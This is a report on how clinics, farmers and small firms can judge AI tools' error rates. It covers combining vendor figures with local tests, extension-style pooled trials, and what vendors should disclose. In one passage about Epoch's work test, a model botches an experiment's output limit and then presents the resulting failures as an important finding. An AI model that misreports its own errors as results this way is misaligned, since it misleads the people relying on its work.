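Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard.

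Epoch doesn't sell either model, so a seller's bias doesn't explain the 17-point gap. The index and the work test contain different tasks. Another test from the same month, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), reversed the order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Even within Epoch's index, the ranking of an earlier pair of models depended on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

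Epoch's first round, a month earlier, had 11 tasks. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks is off by about 25/√11, or 7.5 points. In that case the 17-point gap is probably real, but its true size could easily be 5 or 30 points.

### Which cases count as similar?

Wu's question was about farming, herbicides, sesame and drones. The app presumably has a different error rate for questions on each topic, and Wu can't determine from statistics alone which rate applies to his question. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

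In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain the trade-off in choosing a reference class. A narrow class contains cases more like one's own, but fewer of them. A class of people identical to a given person in every way would contain only that person. So anyone who estimates a rate has to include some cases that differ, and there are many ways to choose them.

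They illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (These particular numbers actually give him away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer was both, and that must be Alfred. Real cases rarely come with such a clue.)

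Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose a vendor estimates the error rate in two ways, by crop and by type of chemical, and the estimates differ for 5,000 of the questions in its logs. The vendor can treat those questions as a class of their own and have experts grade a sample, which will show that at least one of the estimates is wrong. A farmer with one sesame field has no such sample. But the farmer knows about the drone and the crop's growth stage, and so can tell which of the vendor's classes the question belongs in, provided the vendor publishes them.

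### Adding the vendor's figure to local results

A practitioner can combine local experience with the vendor's figure, for example by treating the figure as if it came from a certain number of cases they had already seen.

The usual tool is the beta distribution, which describes what someone believes about an unknown rate. It has two parameters, a and b, which act like a past errors and b past correct answers. It therefore carries as much information as a + b cases, a convention that *Hi3+3* (2020) uses in a method for finding safe drug doses. Statisticians call the starting belief a prior. To update it, the practitioner adds new errors to a and new correct answers to b. The best estimate of the error rate is then

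(w × v + k) / (w + n)

where v is the vendor's error rate, w is the number of cases it counts for, and k is the number of errors in n local answers.

Suppose a vendor reports a 2% error rate, and a clinic finds 3 errors in 30 answers. If the clinic gives the vendor's figure the weight of 100 cases, it starts with 2 errors in 100. Adding its own results gives 5 errors in 130, or 3.8%. If the vendor's cases are less like the clinic's, the clinic might give the figure the weight of only 20 cases. It then starts with 0.4 errors in 20 and ends with 3.4 in 50, or 6.8%.

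| Weight of the vendor's figure | Estimated error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cases (ignored) | 10% | 2% to 23% |
| 20 cases | 6.8% | 2% to 15% |
| 100 cases | 3.8% | 1% to 8% |
| 500 cases | 2.5% | 1% to 4% |

The 3 errors must come from checking all 30 answers, not just from what somebody happened to notice.

### Choosing the weight

The weight should nearly always be smaller than the number of cases the vendor tested. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they add patients from old trials to a new one. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) explains that the old patients must count for less than their number because trials differ by an amount nobody knows exactly. One common method, which *From priors to performance* (2026) describes, multiplies the number of old cases by a factor between 0 and 1. If the vendor tested 5,000 questions, a factor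 of 0.02 gives a weight of 100, and a factor of 0.004 gives 20.

Few clinicians would have any feeling for whether 0.02 is right. It is easier to ask how much the tool's error rate varies between sites. If it typically differs from the vendor's figure by s, the matching weight is

w = v(1 − v)/s² − 1

With a vendor rate of 2%, a typical difference of 1.4 percentage points gives a weight of about 100, and a difference of 3 points gives about 20. A weight of 100 implies that only about one site in 3,000 has an error rate above 10%, while a weight of 20 implies that about one in 30 does.

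If the clinic could use only one of the two sources, its own rate would on average be closer to the truth than the vendor's figure once n is larger than w. The clinic's rate becomes as accurate as the vendor's figure after 20 checked answers if the error rate varies by 3 points between sites, but only after 100 if it varies by 1.4. Combining the two is more accurate than using either alone, as long as w is about right.

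The clinic's own results give little help in choosing the weight. The probability of exactly 3 errors in 30 answers is 2.9% under a weight of 100 and 3.5% under a weight of 20, so the results hardly favour either. Some methods set the weight automatically from the data, but *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) warns that they cannot determine whether an outside study is suitable. Whitehead (2024), in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights*, instead proposes weights that experts can read as the probability that the old data are irrelevant. These weights are easier to discuss, but experts must still use judgement to set them.

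To decide how much weight to give the vendor's error rate, a clinic can ask whether the vendor tested the current version in the clinic's language and on similar patients, and whether it counted the same things as errors. Each "no" is a reason to lower the weight, and may also be a reason to start from a higher error rate, since most medical models do worse outside the place where they were developed. If the clinic starts from 4% instead of 2%, with a weight of 20, its estimate rises from 6.8% to 7.6%.

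It should also write the weight down before looking at its own results. Otherwise a manager who likes the tool can pick 500 and report 2.5%, and one who dislikes it can pick zero and report 10%. Drug regulators have the same concern. The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on such methods in January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. According to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the agency wants companies to assess how relevant the outside data are and to consider what happens if the new results contradict them. It also recommends stating the outside data's influence in terms such as an equivalent number of patients.

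### The argument for testing at every site

Youssef and colleagues think hospitals rely too much on external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Researchers often choose the outside data because it is easy to get, and a good result applies only to that place and period. Youssef and colleagues propose "recurring local validation", in which each hospital would test a model on its own past records before using it, then run it silently, recording its output and comparing it with what turned out to be true. The hospital would repeat the tests for as long as it used the model. Companies that run AI models at scale already do this routinely.

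Youssef and colleagues argue that a model's good results on similar patients elsewhere don't justify skipping local tests, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. Even two hospitals with similar patients may differ in equipment and procedures.

They argue for this but offer no trial showing that hospitals that test locally harm fewer patients. They are also writing about models that a hospital can retrain on its own data. A clinic usually can't retrain a commercial chatbot, so it can only change the chatbot's instructions, limit what staff use it for, or stop using it.

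*From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever fully validated, but it calls external tests essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. A vendor that tested its tool at ten hospitals and published all ten error rates would show buyers how much the rate varies between sites, which they need to know to weigh the vendor's figures against their own results. Testing at the buyer's own site would then show where that site falls in the range.

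### What a small site can do

A clinic with three doctors or a farming cooperative can test a tool in a few hours. The numbers here are only an example.

1. Collect 60 questions from past cases where the right answer is now known from a lab result, a specialist's letter or an agronomist's inspection. Choose 40 at random from everyday work, and 20 where a mistake would be expensive. Write down the correct answers before asking the tool. Only the random 40 can estimate the error rate, while the other 20 are there to find blind spots.
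2. Run the tool silently for a few weeks. The practitioner decides first and writes the decision down, then asks the tool, and acts on its answer only if it points to a danger the practitioner had missed. Check every case where the two disagree, and also a few random cases where they agree, because both can be wrong.
3. Have someone other than the main user grade the answers, without knowing which tool wrote them. At five minutes each, 60 answers take five hours. If a second grader disagrees about 5 of them, the error rate is uncertain by up to 8 percentage points before anyone considers chance.
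4. Repeat the same 60 questions after each update, and every few months in any case, since vendors don't always announce updates. Compare the results question by question. If an update breaks 10% of the tool's correct answers, some of them will almost certainly show up. If it breaks 2%, at least one will show up about 70% of the time. Running the set twice on the same version first shows how much the answers vary without an update.

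*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends that a single hospital follow a similar order, testing a tool on past records, then running it silently, then using it in clinical care. It warns that good results on past records alone shouldn't automatically justify using the tool at the bedside.

Epoch's work test is a documented example of a small organisation doing several of these things. It began when one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over tasks from Ho's own job to AI, which failed at all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger version, in which staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

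Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported the first round in October. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, but the researchers considered every task a failure because they would have rejected or revised the same work from a colleague. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on ones that needed judgement.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who knew less about such experiments could easily have believed it.

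In the October test, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A small firm would probably find a single-task result like this more useful than an average score.

By the November round, both companies had released new versions. Fable's score had risen from 65% to 82%, while Astra's was still 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed much the same, Fable's update helped Epoch a great deal and Astra's hardly at all. But Epoch designs AI tests professionally, and most small firms would find it harder to write and grade 11 realistic tasks.

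### What local tests still miss

Sixty questions are far too few to reveal rare but serious errors. By the rule of three, even 60 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of up to 5%.

A local average can hide a weakness, just as a vendor's can. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* warns that a model trained on urban patients may predict risk inaccurately for rural ones. If only 3 of a clinic's 60 questions are about farm workers, the tool could get all three wrong and still score 95%.

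The people who write the correct answers may share the tool's mistakes. In Kano, the physicians whose judgement served as the standard left out the same blood tests as the health workers and the language model. A clinic that grades a tool against its own habits will miss the mistakes they share and mark the tool wrong where it rightly disagrees. Getting some of the answers from an outside specialist or a lab reduces this problem, but few sites can get all 60 that way.

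Old cases also can't show how a tool will handle a pest that arrives next year or a tax rule that changes in April. The cooperative can add questions about these once it knows the answers, but by then some members will already have asked the app.

A silent test measures the tool's answers, not what people do with them. Staff may follow its bad advice, ignore its good advice or stop thinking as carefully once they have it. The comparison also gets harder after the clinic starts using the tool, because the doctors' decisions are no longer independent of it. To keep the comparison fair, the clinic would have to continue handling some cases without the tool.

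## How do extension services replace one person's sample with shared trials?

A clinic that grades 60 answers learns something about its own tool, but too little to rule out rare but disastrous errors. Forty clinics that each graded 60 answers and shared the results would learn much more. Extension services have helped farmers judge seeds, sprays and planting methods this way for over a century.

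The American service, the Cooperative Extension System, dates from the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. USDA NIFA, the agency that oversees it for the federal government, describes three tiers. The agency sets priorities and distributes money, state universities run the programmes, and local agents advise the public from offices in or near almost all of the country's 3,000 counties. A new practice typically passes through the system like this:

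1. A research station compares it with the standard practice on small plots, where staff can keep everything else the same.
2. Researchers and farmers repeat the comparison on working farms in different places, over several years.
3. University specialists combine the results and write a recommendation for a region or soil type.
4. A county agent explains it to local farmers, and often persuades one of them to plant a demonstration that the others can visit.
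5. Farmers tell the agent what went wrong, and the agent passes this on to the researchers, who may start a new trial.

Demonstrations are older than the rest of the extension system. In 1903 Seaman Knapp, whose work led to the county agents, persuaded Walter Porter, a farmer near Terrell, Texas, to try better methods on part of his land. Local businessmen promised to cover any loss, and Porter estimated that he made about $700 more than usual. Knapp believed that farmers may doubt what they hear or see, but not what they do themselves. That makes a demonstration persuasive even when it is poor evidence. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Types of On-Farm Demonstrations* describes soybean varieties planted in strips across a field whose west side is more productive, so whichever varieties are planted there will look better.

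### A bean field and a hailstorm

Bauder, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Field Studies*, describe a 2016 trial of two ways of planting pinto beans in Nebraska. One used rows 7.5 inches apart and 120,000 plants per acre, and the other used rows 30 inches apart and 90,000 plants per acre. The field held six pairs of 1,400-foot strips, with the two methods in random order within each pair. The narrow rows yielded 52 bushels per acre and the wide rows 44. A difference of 2 bushels would have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

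In August, hail had damaged one half of the field more than the other:

| Bushels per acre | Half with more hail | Half with less hail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rows | 49 | 54 |
| Wide rows | 43 | 45 |

Many farmers would have planted half the field with narrow rows and half with wide ones. They would have measured a gain of 4 bushels from narrow rows if the worst hail hit the narrow rows, and 11 if it hit the wide ones. Either result would have favoured narrow rows, but only because the real gain was large. The hail reduced yields by about 3.5 bushels on average, so if narrow rows had really been only 2 bushels better, they could have yielded 1.5 bushels less than the wide rows in the split field. Farmers can see hail, but differences in drainage or old fertiliser can distort a result without being noticed.

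The trial still covered only one field in one year. It also changed row spacing and plant numbers together, so it cannot show which raised the yield. In *Conducting On-Farm Trials*, an Iowa State University guide, Licht (2019) tells farmers to change one thing at a time, repeat each treatment at least four times, and persuade a neighbour to run the same trial.

Testing at more sites helps most when the effect is small. Many American soybean farmers plant seed coated with neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide. *Neonicotinoid seed treatments of soybean provide negligible benefits to US farmers* (Mourtzinis, Krupke and colleagues, 2019) combined 194 replicated trials run in 14 states between 2006 and 2017. Adding the insecticide to a fungicide coating raised yields by an average of 0.04 tonnes per hectare, or about 1%, and the researchers found little evidence that the coatings paid for themselves.

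No farmer could have learned this alone. Suppose the yields of neighbouring strips typically differ by 0.4 tonnes for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.04 tonnes, a farmer would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 / 0.04)² = 784

pairs of strips. The combined trials had 11,146 plots.

The same data can show where a product does pay. The insecticide helped most on unirrigated fields with narrow rows and early-maturing varieties, where it added 0.19 tonnes. But the researchers found this group by searching many combinations, so the figure may be too high.

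Extension can also be slow. The first of these trials took place in 2006, but the combined result appeared in 2019, when farmers were probably planting coated seed on more than half of the soybean area. In the decade before the coatings arrived, they had used insecticide on about 5% of the soybean area.

### Three ways of reaching farmers

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the World Bank financed a system called training and visit in dozens of countries. Specialists taught agents a new lesson every two weeks, and the agents took it to selected "contact farmers", who were supposed to teach their neighbours. In 1987 Gershon Feder, Lawrence Lau and Roger Slade estimated that the system returned at least 15% on its cost in northwest India. An early study in Kenya also reported high returns, but when Madhur Gautam and Jock Anderson reanalysed its data in 1999, they could not establish a positive return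 after allowing for differences between regions.

The contact farmers seem to have done little to spread new methods to their neighbours. In a randomised trial in Mozambique, Florence Kondylis, Valerie Mueller and Jessica Zhu (2017) compared the usual system with one that trained the contact farmers directly. The directly trained farmers used the new methods much more, but their neighbours' use hardly changed.

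Farmer field schools began in Indonesia in 1989. About 25 farmers meet every week for a season to inspect two plots, one grown in the usual way and one with new methods, and discuss the differences. This could help with the problem that Hanna and colleagues found among seaweed farmers, because members practise noticing things they had ignored. A 2014 review by Hugh Waddington and colleagues found that the schools raised yields by about 13% and profits by about a fifth. But most of the studies did not assign farmers at random, so keener farmers may account for some of the gain. The review found no sign that neighbours benefited. Feder, Rinku Murgai and Jaime Quizon (2004) found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use from Indonesia's national programme.

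The best evidence on phone advice is about text messages. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six randomised experiments with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended inputs such as agricultural lime, which makes acidic soil more suitable for maize. The researchers tracked farmers' purchases through sales records and discount coupons, because in some of the experiments farmers reported using more lime than the purchase data showed.

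The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives odds of 0.136, or a probability of 11.9%. This is a gain of about 2 percentage points, roughly the same as the average gain across the experiments.

Some of the six experiments found a significant effect and others did not, but their results are consistent with a similar effect everywhere. Reliably detecting an increase from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 farmers in each group, so a smaller trial could easily have missed it. An organisation that ran only one of these programmes might have concluded that texting was useless.

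Adding a phone call from a field officer made no measurable difference, and neither did telling farmers that the advice came from local soil data. Repeating the messages helped a little. The effect faded after one season unless the messages continued, so they may have worked partly as reminders.

The gain is far smaller than that from field schools, but a text costs a fraction of a cent to send. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that the benefits are 46 times the cost if a programme is large enough. They based this on agronomic estimates of the inputs' effects, not on measured yields. An earlier review by Fabregas, Kremer and Frank Schilbach (2019) found that phone advice raised yields by about 4%.

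Video falls between the two in cost. Digital Green, which later built FarmerChat, films farmers demonstrating a practice and shows the videos to other farmers. Pethe puts the cost of this method at about $3.50 for each practice a farmer adopts, compared with $35 for conventional extension.

### Too few agents, and dealers who fill the gap

India has about 200,000 public extension agents, or one for every 1,150 farmers, according to Pethe. An agent who made four visits a day on 220 days a year would make 880 visits, fewer than one per farmer. In most countries the ratio is between 1,000 and 2,000 farmers per agent, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*

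The visits are also unevenly spread. Pethe cites research from India in which government officers were 22 times as likely to reach large farmers as those with less than a hectare. They also reached women farmers and those in dry or remote areas less often. These farmers can least afford a failed experiment, so they have the most to gain from other people's trials.

*The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (Bickell, 2024), a report for Congress, shows that US federal funding for extension rose from $477 million in 2017 to $562 million in 2024, but fell by about 4% when adjusted for inflation.

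Where agents are scarce, farmers turn to the dealers who sell them seeds and chemicals. A dealer sees many farms and hears about failures that a single farmer would not, but earns nothing by recommending that a farmer spray less or wait a week. Trials like the soybean ones are useful partly because they can support advice to buy nothing.

Selling can also spread a good product faster. In a trial in the Indian state of Odisha, Manzoor Dar and colleagues (2024) gave private dealers in some areas information about a flood-tolerant rice variety, and used the usual public approach of working with selected farmers in others. Adoption was over 50% higher in the areas with informed dealers. But earlier trials had already shown that the variety worked. Dealers who profit from a product may be good at promoting it, but someone else has to test whether it works.

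### Extension for clinics and small firms

Drug company sales representatives visit doctors in a role similar to the dealer's. In academic detailing, a pharmacist or doctor with nothing to sell makes similar visits to explain what the trials show. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai (1983) tested this with 435 American doctors who were overusing certain drugs. Doctors who were offered the visits cut their prescriptions of those drugs by 14% relative to the control group, while printed material alone had no such effect. A 2007 Cochrane review of 69 trials of educational visits found that they typically improved prescribing by about 5 percentage points.

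The United States copied the extension model more directly in 2009, when Congress created 62 regional extension centres to help clinics adopt electronic health records. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that doctors who worked with a centre were 2.9 times as likely to earn a federal payment for using such records. But these doctors had chosen to sign up, and were probably already more interested in electronic records. The centres also had a narrower job than farm extension, since they helped clinics install systems but did not run trials of which systems gave good advice.

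For firms, the closest American counterparts are the small business development centres, which advise owners at about 1,000 locations, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small factories. Evaluations of the business centres have relied heavily on clients' estimates of what the advice was worth, and owners are poor judges of that. The evidence on factories is better, though here too the plants had chosen to take part. Ron Jarmin (1999) found that labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more over five years in plants that used manufacturing extension than in similar plants that did not.

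A randomised trial of 2,820 firms in China tested pooling more directly. Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl (2018) put managers of young firms into small groups that met every month for a year, and compared their firms with others that had no meetings. The meetings raised revenue by about 8%. The managers shared business information and contacts, which an owner who consults only a chatbot does not get. But meetings cannot replace a trial, because ten owners who follow the same bad pricing advice in the same good year may agree that it worked.

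### What extension bodies are doing with AI

ExtensionBot, a chatbot that answers from extension publications, is the largest AI project in American extension. Oklahoma State University's *OSU Extension reaches new audiences with AI chatbot* reports that it went live on the university's site and six other extension sites in September 2024. Extension Foundation's *ExtensionBot* reports a maximum budget of $180,000 a year and over 60,000 conversations in the year to April 2025, or at most about $3 per conversation.

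Other universities have been more cautious. Oregon State University Extension's *ExtensionBot Demo* offers the tool only to staff, and Mississippi State University Extension's *AI can help MSU Extension provide better help users* describes an evaluation of whether the tool suits the state. Penn State has tested general chatbots and launched its own tool.

ExtensionBot's main selling point is that it draws only on verified material, but this did not make it measurably more accurate on the AI AgriBench test. Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy, and more than half scored above 90%. Adding a search through extension documents, as ExtensionBot does, did not significantly improve a leading model's accuracy. ExtensionBot's links to its sources may still be useful.

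High scores on this test are also weak evidence of how well a tool handles the riskiest questions. The test leaves out the choice of seeds and chemicals, and any decision that depends on data from a particular farm, so it would not include a question like Wu's. The selection process also favoured uncontroversial questions, although farmers also ask questions on which experts disagree. The organisers kept the 416 of 951 draft items that every reviewer rated as good. At least 85 of the others had one reviewer who rated them good and another who rated them unusable.

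Staff in the field seem to want more guidance than they have. The *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found enthusiasm among extension leaders in 2025, along with gaps in policy and training. Agents and educators who spoke to the researchers in February 2026 talked more about workload, unclear policy and ethics. The survey of leaders had only 47 responses, so it gives a rough picture.

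India's Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot, has answered over 8.2 million queries about a programme that pays subsidies into farmers' bank accounts, according to the World Bank. This is a relatively safe place to start, because whether a payment has gone through has a clear answer. In its February 2026 budget, the Indian government announced Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool that is also meant to give farming advice. The European Union funds a network of Digital Innovation Hubs where small firms can test technology before paying for it. In October 2025 the European Commission said it would turn these into centres for trying out AI.

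The World Bank also reports that Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, achieved yield increases of 1.6 times and profit gains of up to 4.7 times, but it doesn't describe a comparison group. Earlier phone services raised yields by about 4% in trials, so a ministry shouldn't rely on gains this large until a trial confirms them.

### A pooled trial of an AI adviser

Nobody seems to have tested an AI adviser in the way that extension services test a seed. AI AgriBench comes closest, since it has shared questions and a public ranking, but its questions come from publications and AI models grade the answers. A pooled trial could follow Licht's rules, with counties in place of farms and questions in place of strips. The control would be whatever advice farmers get without the tool. Here is one possible design, with invented numbers:

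1. Forty extension offices each contribute 40 questions. They pick 30 at random from what local farmers have asked, and 10 about decisions where a mistake could ruin a crop or poison somebody. Records of such questions already exist. AIFARMS (2025), an AI research institute based in Illinois, describes two tests built from thousands of exchanges between the public and experts on the Ask Extension service.
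2. Local agents write down the acceptable answers before anyone asks the tool. When Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists on 114 questions, they found that few had a single right answer, because it depended on the previous crop, the fertiliser already in the soil and what the farmer could afford. The agents should therefore also list what an adviser needs to ask first. Koo, in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, gives an early example of why this matters. ChatGPT's advice on weeds in Nigerian cassava was technically accurate, but some of it called for materials that small farmers might not be able to afford.
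3. Staff put the questions to the tool through the same app and in the same language that farmers use, and record the date and version. Human advisers answer the same questions in writing.
4. Two graders in each county mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the tool. They mark dangerous errors separately.
5. The organisers publish the number of errors and the number of questions for each crop, type of question and version of the tool.
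6. They repeat the test after each update, replacing some of the questions so that vendors can't train their tools on all of them.

Each grader would read 80 answers. At five minutes each, that takes under seven hours, not much longer than the clinic in the previous section, working alone, spent testing a tool. Each county would get results from 1,200 random questions instead of 30. If the tool makes 2 errors in one county's 30 questions, its true error rate there could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. If it makes 60 errors in 1,200, the range is roughly 4% to 6%, or slightly wider if errors cluster by county. The trial could also detect the difference between a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and advisers who are wrong 8% of the time, which takes about 1,050 questions for each.

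The 400 high-risk questions matter at least as much. If the tool answers all of them without a dangerous error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% on its rate of such errors. The tool could still make a dangerous error on one in 133 high-risk questions, but a county testing only its own 10 could not establish a limit nearly that low.

Results for a single crop would be much less precise. With 12 crops, there would be about 100 random questions on each, and 5 errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate of 2% to 11%. The organisers would have to publish these ranges along with the rates, or farmers would choose between tools based on differences due only to chance.

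An AI judge could do some of the grading when the test is repeated. In *AgriGym* (2026), an AI judge scored 40 farm consultations, and its ranking closely matched that of an agricultural expert who had not seen its scores (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Collis and colleagues also found that an AI judge gave scores similar to those of agronomists, but it could not detect small differences between models. An AI judge could therefore flag answers that changed after an update, and people could grade those along with a random sample of the rest.

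Extension agents in one county may make the same mistakes, as a clinic's staff can. Having a few graders from other regions mark the same answers would reveal disagreements but not settle who was right, which sometimes only a field trial can do.

Vendors may also refuse to take part, or agree only if they can keep a bad result private. Organisers can download a consumer app and question it without the vendor's help. For a tool sold under contract, a ministry or cooperative could make participation a condition of buying it. Nebraska went further with tractors, and since 1919 has required manufacturers by law to submit them for testing.

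The trial would grade answers rather than harvests, so it would still need the last step of the extension model. Agents could phone a random sample of the tool's users a few weeks after the users asked for advice, and again after the harvest, to find out what they did and what happened. The sample has to be random because farmers seldom report small losses unprompted.

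## What should vendors and deployers tell users about error rates?

In 1916 Wilmot Crozier, a farmer in Polk County, Nebraska, bought a Ford tractor made by a Minnesota firm that had no connection to Henry Ford. The firm had hired a man named Ford and put his name on its machines. According to Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (1970), Crozier had so much trouble with the tractor that he demanded a replacement, which was just as bad. He traded that for a used tractor of another make, but only his fourth machine gave him decent service. Crozier was also a state legislator, and History Nebraska's *Wilmot F. Crozier and Tractor Testing in Nebraska* quotes him wondering how to "induce all tractor companies to tell the truth".

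His bill passed almost unanimously in March 1919. From July, nobody could sell a tractor in Nebraska without a state permit. To get one, the maker had to submit the tractor to the University of Nebraska, where a board of three engineers tested it and compared the results with the maker's published claims. If the results didn't support the claims, the state refused the permit. Dealers could sell under a temporary permit until the engineers had tested their model.

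Tractor contests had existed for years, but their methods varied so much that the results settled little, and the organisers gave those results to the makers in confidence. Some makers wanted to fight the new law in court, although in April 1919 their trade association had asked the federal government to test tractors and certify the results. They probably objected to facing a different test in every state, or to losing sales over a bad result, rather than to testing itself.

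The first tractor completed the tests in April 1920, and 65 had done so by late October. Makers withdrew 38 of the 103 applications, 35 before the tractors arrived and three after preliminary tests. Some makers presumably expected to fail, though others may have run out of money, since many were small and struggling.

The engineers also found that tractor makers had exaggerated without exactly lying. Some advertised the power of the bare engine, not what reached the plough. Others calculated the pull as if the wheels never slipped. A few did not know how powerful their tractors were and had repeated figures from their parts suppliers. An AI vendor does much the same when it builds an app on another company's model and quotes that company's benchmark scores.

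Tractors tested in 1927 got about 30% more work out of a gallon of fuel than those tested in 1920. Engines would have improved anyway, so the law may have contributed little to the gain. But European manufacturers later brought their tractors to Nebraska for testing, apparently because buyers believed the results.

### The case for a duty, and the case against

A farmer would need years to estimate an app's error rate, and might never manage it without feedback, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest. A vendor can ask its app 1,000 questions in an afternoon. At five minutes per answer, an agronomist could grade them in about 83 hours, which would cost about $4,200 at $50 an hour. With 10,000 users, that is about 42 cents per user. If every user ran the same test, together they would spend about $42 million to learn the same number.

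The vendor also earns money when people rely on its tool, whether or not the tool is reliable. If it knows that the app gets a fifth of spraying questions wrong and still advertises expert advice, it is profiting from its users' ignorance. And it can warn all of them in one message, while a farmer who discovers a dangerous error can warn only a few neighbours. A ministry doesn't profit from a free chatbot, but it can still measure errors and warn users far more easily than they can discover the errors themselves.

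The opposing view is that a notice telling users to check the answers is enough. The farmer is an adult who knows what the crop is worth, can see the field, and has the last chance to stop the sprayer. Nobody expects a farming magazine or a neighbour to publish an error rate. A farmer who reads "98% accurate" might even stop checking. If users want error rates, honest vendors can win customers by publishing them.

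This last argument works only if customers can tell who is honest. Michelson and colleagues cite a study of Chinese watermelon sellers, who could build a reputation for sweet fruit only if doing so was cheap enough and customers learned quickly. A watermelon buyer finds out the same day whether the fruit is sweet, but someone who asked an app for a sowing date may never find out whether the advice was good. A magazine is a better comparison, but it prints the same advice for everybody, so other experts can read it and object, whereas only Wu saw the plan that killed his sesame.

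General disclaimers about AI errors have worked poorly in experiments. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which medical students saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with no measurable effect on how they used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with help from a language model. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced excessive trust in some cases, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

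Telling users to check everything is also impractical. A farmer who asks one question a day and spends ten minutes checking each answer would spend 61 hours a year on checks. If only ten of those questions are about herbicides and the farmer knows these are the risky ones, checking them takes under two hours. The farmer can't tell from a general warning which ten to check.

The opposing view is right that users bear some responsibility. If Wu had known that his app got one in five such questions wrong and sprayed anyway, most of the blame would have been his. But it is hard to blame people for a risk that they could not have known about and the company could have measured. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

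### Who should do what

Vendors and deployers know different things about a tool, so they could divide the work like this:

| Task | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the finished product, and retest it after each update | Test it on the site's own cases, in the users' language |
| Limits | List the uses it has not tested | Add local problems, such as products that farmers can't buy |
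| Comparison | Publish results for earlier versions | Measure the advice that users would otherwise get |
| Telling users | Publish the figures and announce updates | Show the relevant figure where people use the tool |
| Follow-up | Investigate reported errors and warn other deployers | Ask a random sample of users what happened, and report errors |

Neither vendors nor deployers can provide all of this information alone. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026), AI experts who build or install medical tools said that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations matter.

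The same article describes a tool used for the wrong purpose. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished treatment. Researchers applied it to choosing a first treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. An accurate error rate for predicting recurrence would not have prevented this, because choosing a treatment is a different task. A deployer that puts a tool to a new use should therefore take on the vendor's duty to test it for that use.

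With a consumer app like Wu's, one company usually has both sets of duties. A three-doctor clinic can't do everything in the right-hand column, but it can tell staff which parts nobody has done.

### A model statement

Here is what a good statement might look like for an invented farming app. Before the answer to a question about killing weeds in sesame, the farmer sees two sentences:

> In our tests, this app gave wrong answers to 22 of 100 questions about weedkillers on minor crops, and 9 of those answers could have ruined a crop or poisoned someone. Call your county adviser before you spray.

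A link leads to the full results:

| Type of question | App's wrong answers | Plausible error rate (95% range) | Dangerous answers | County advisers' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing dates and fertiliser | 20 of 400 | 3% to 8% | 0 | 28 of 400 |
| Pests and diseases | 18 of 300 | 4% to 9% | 1 | 24 of 300 |
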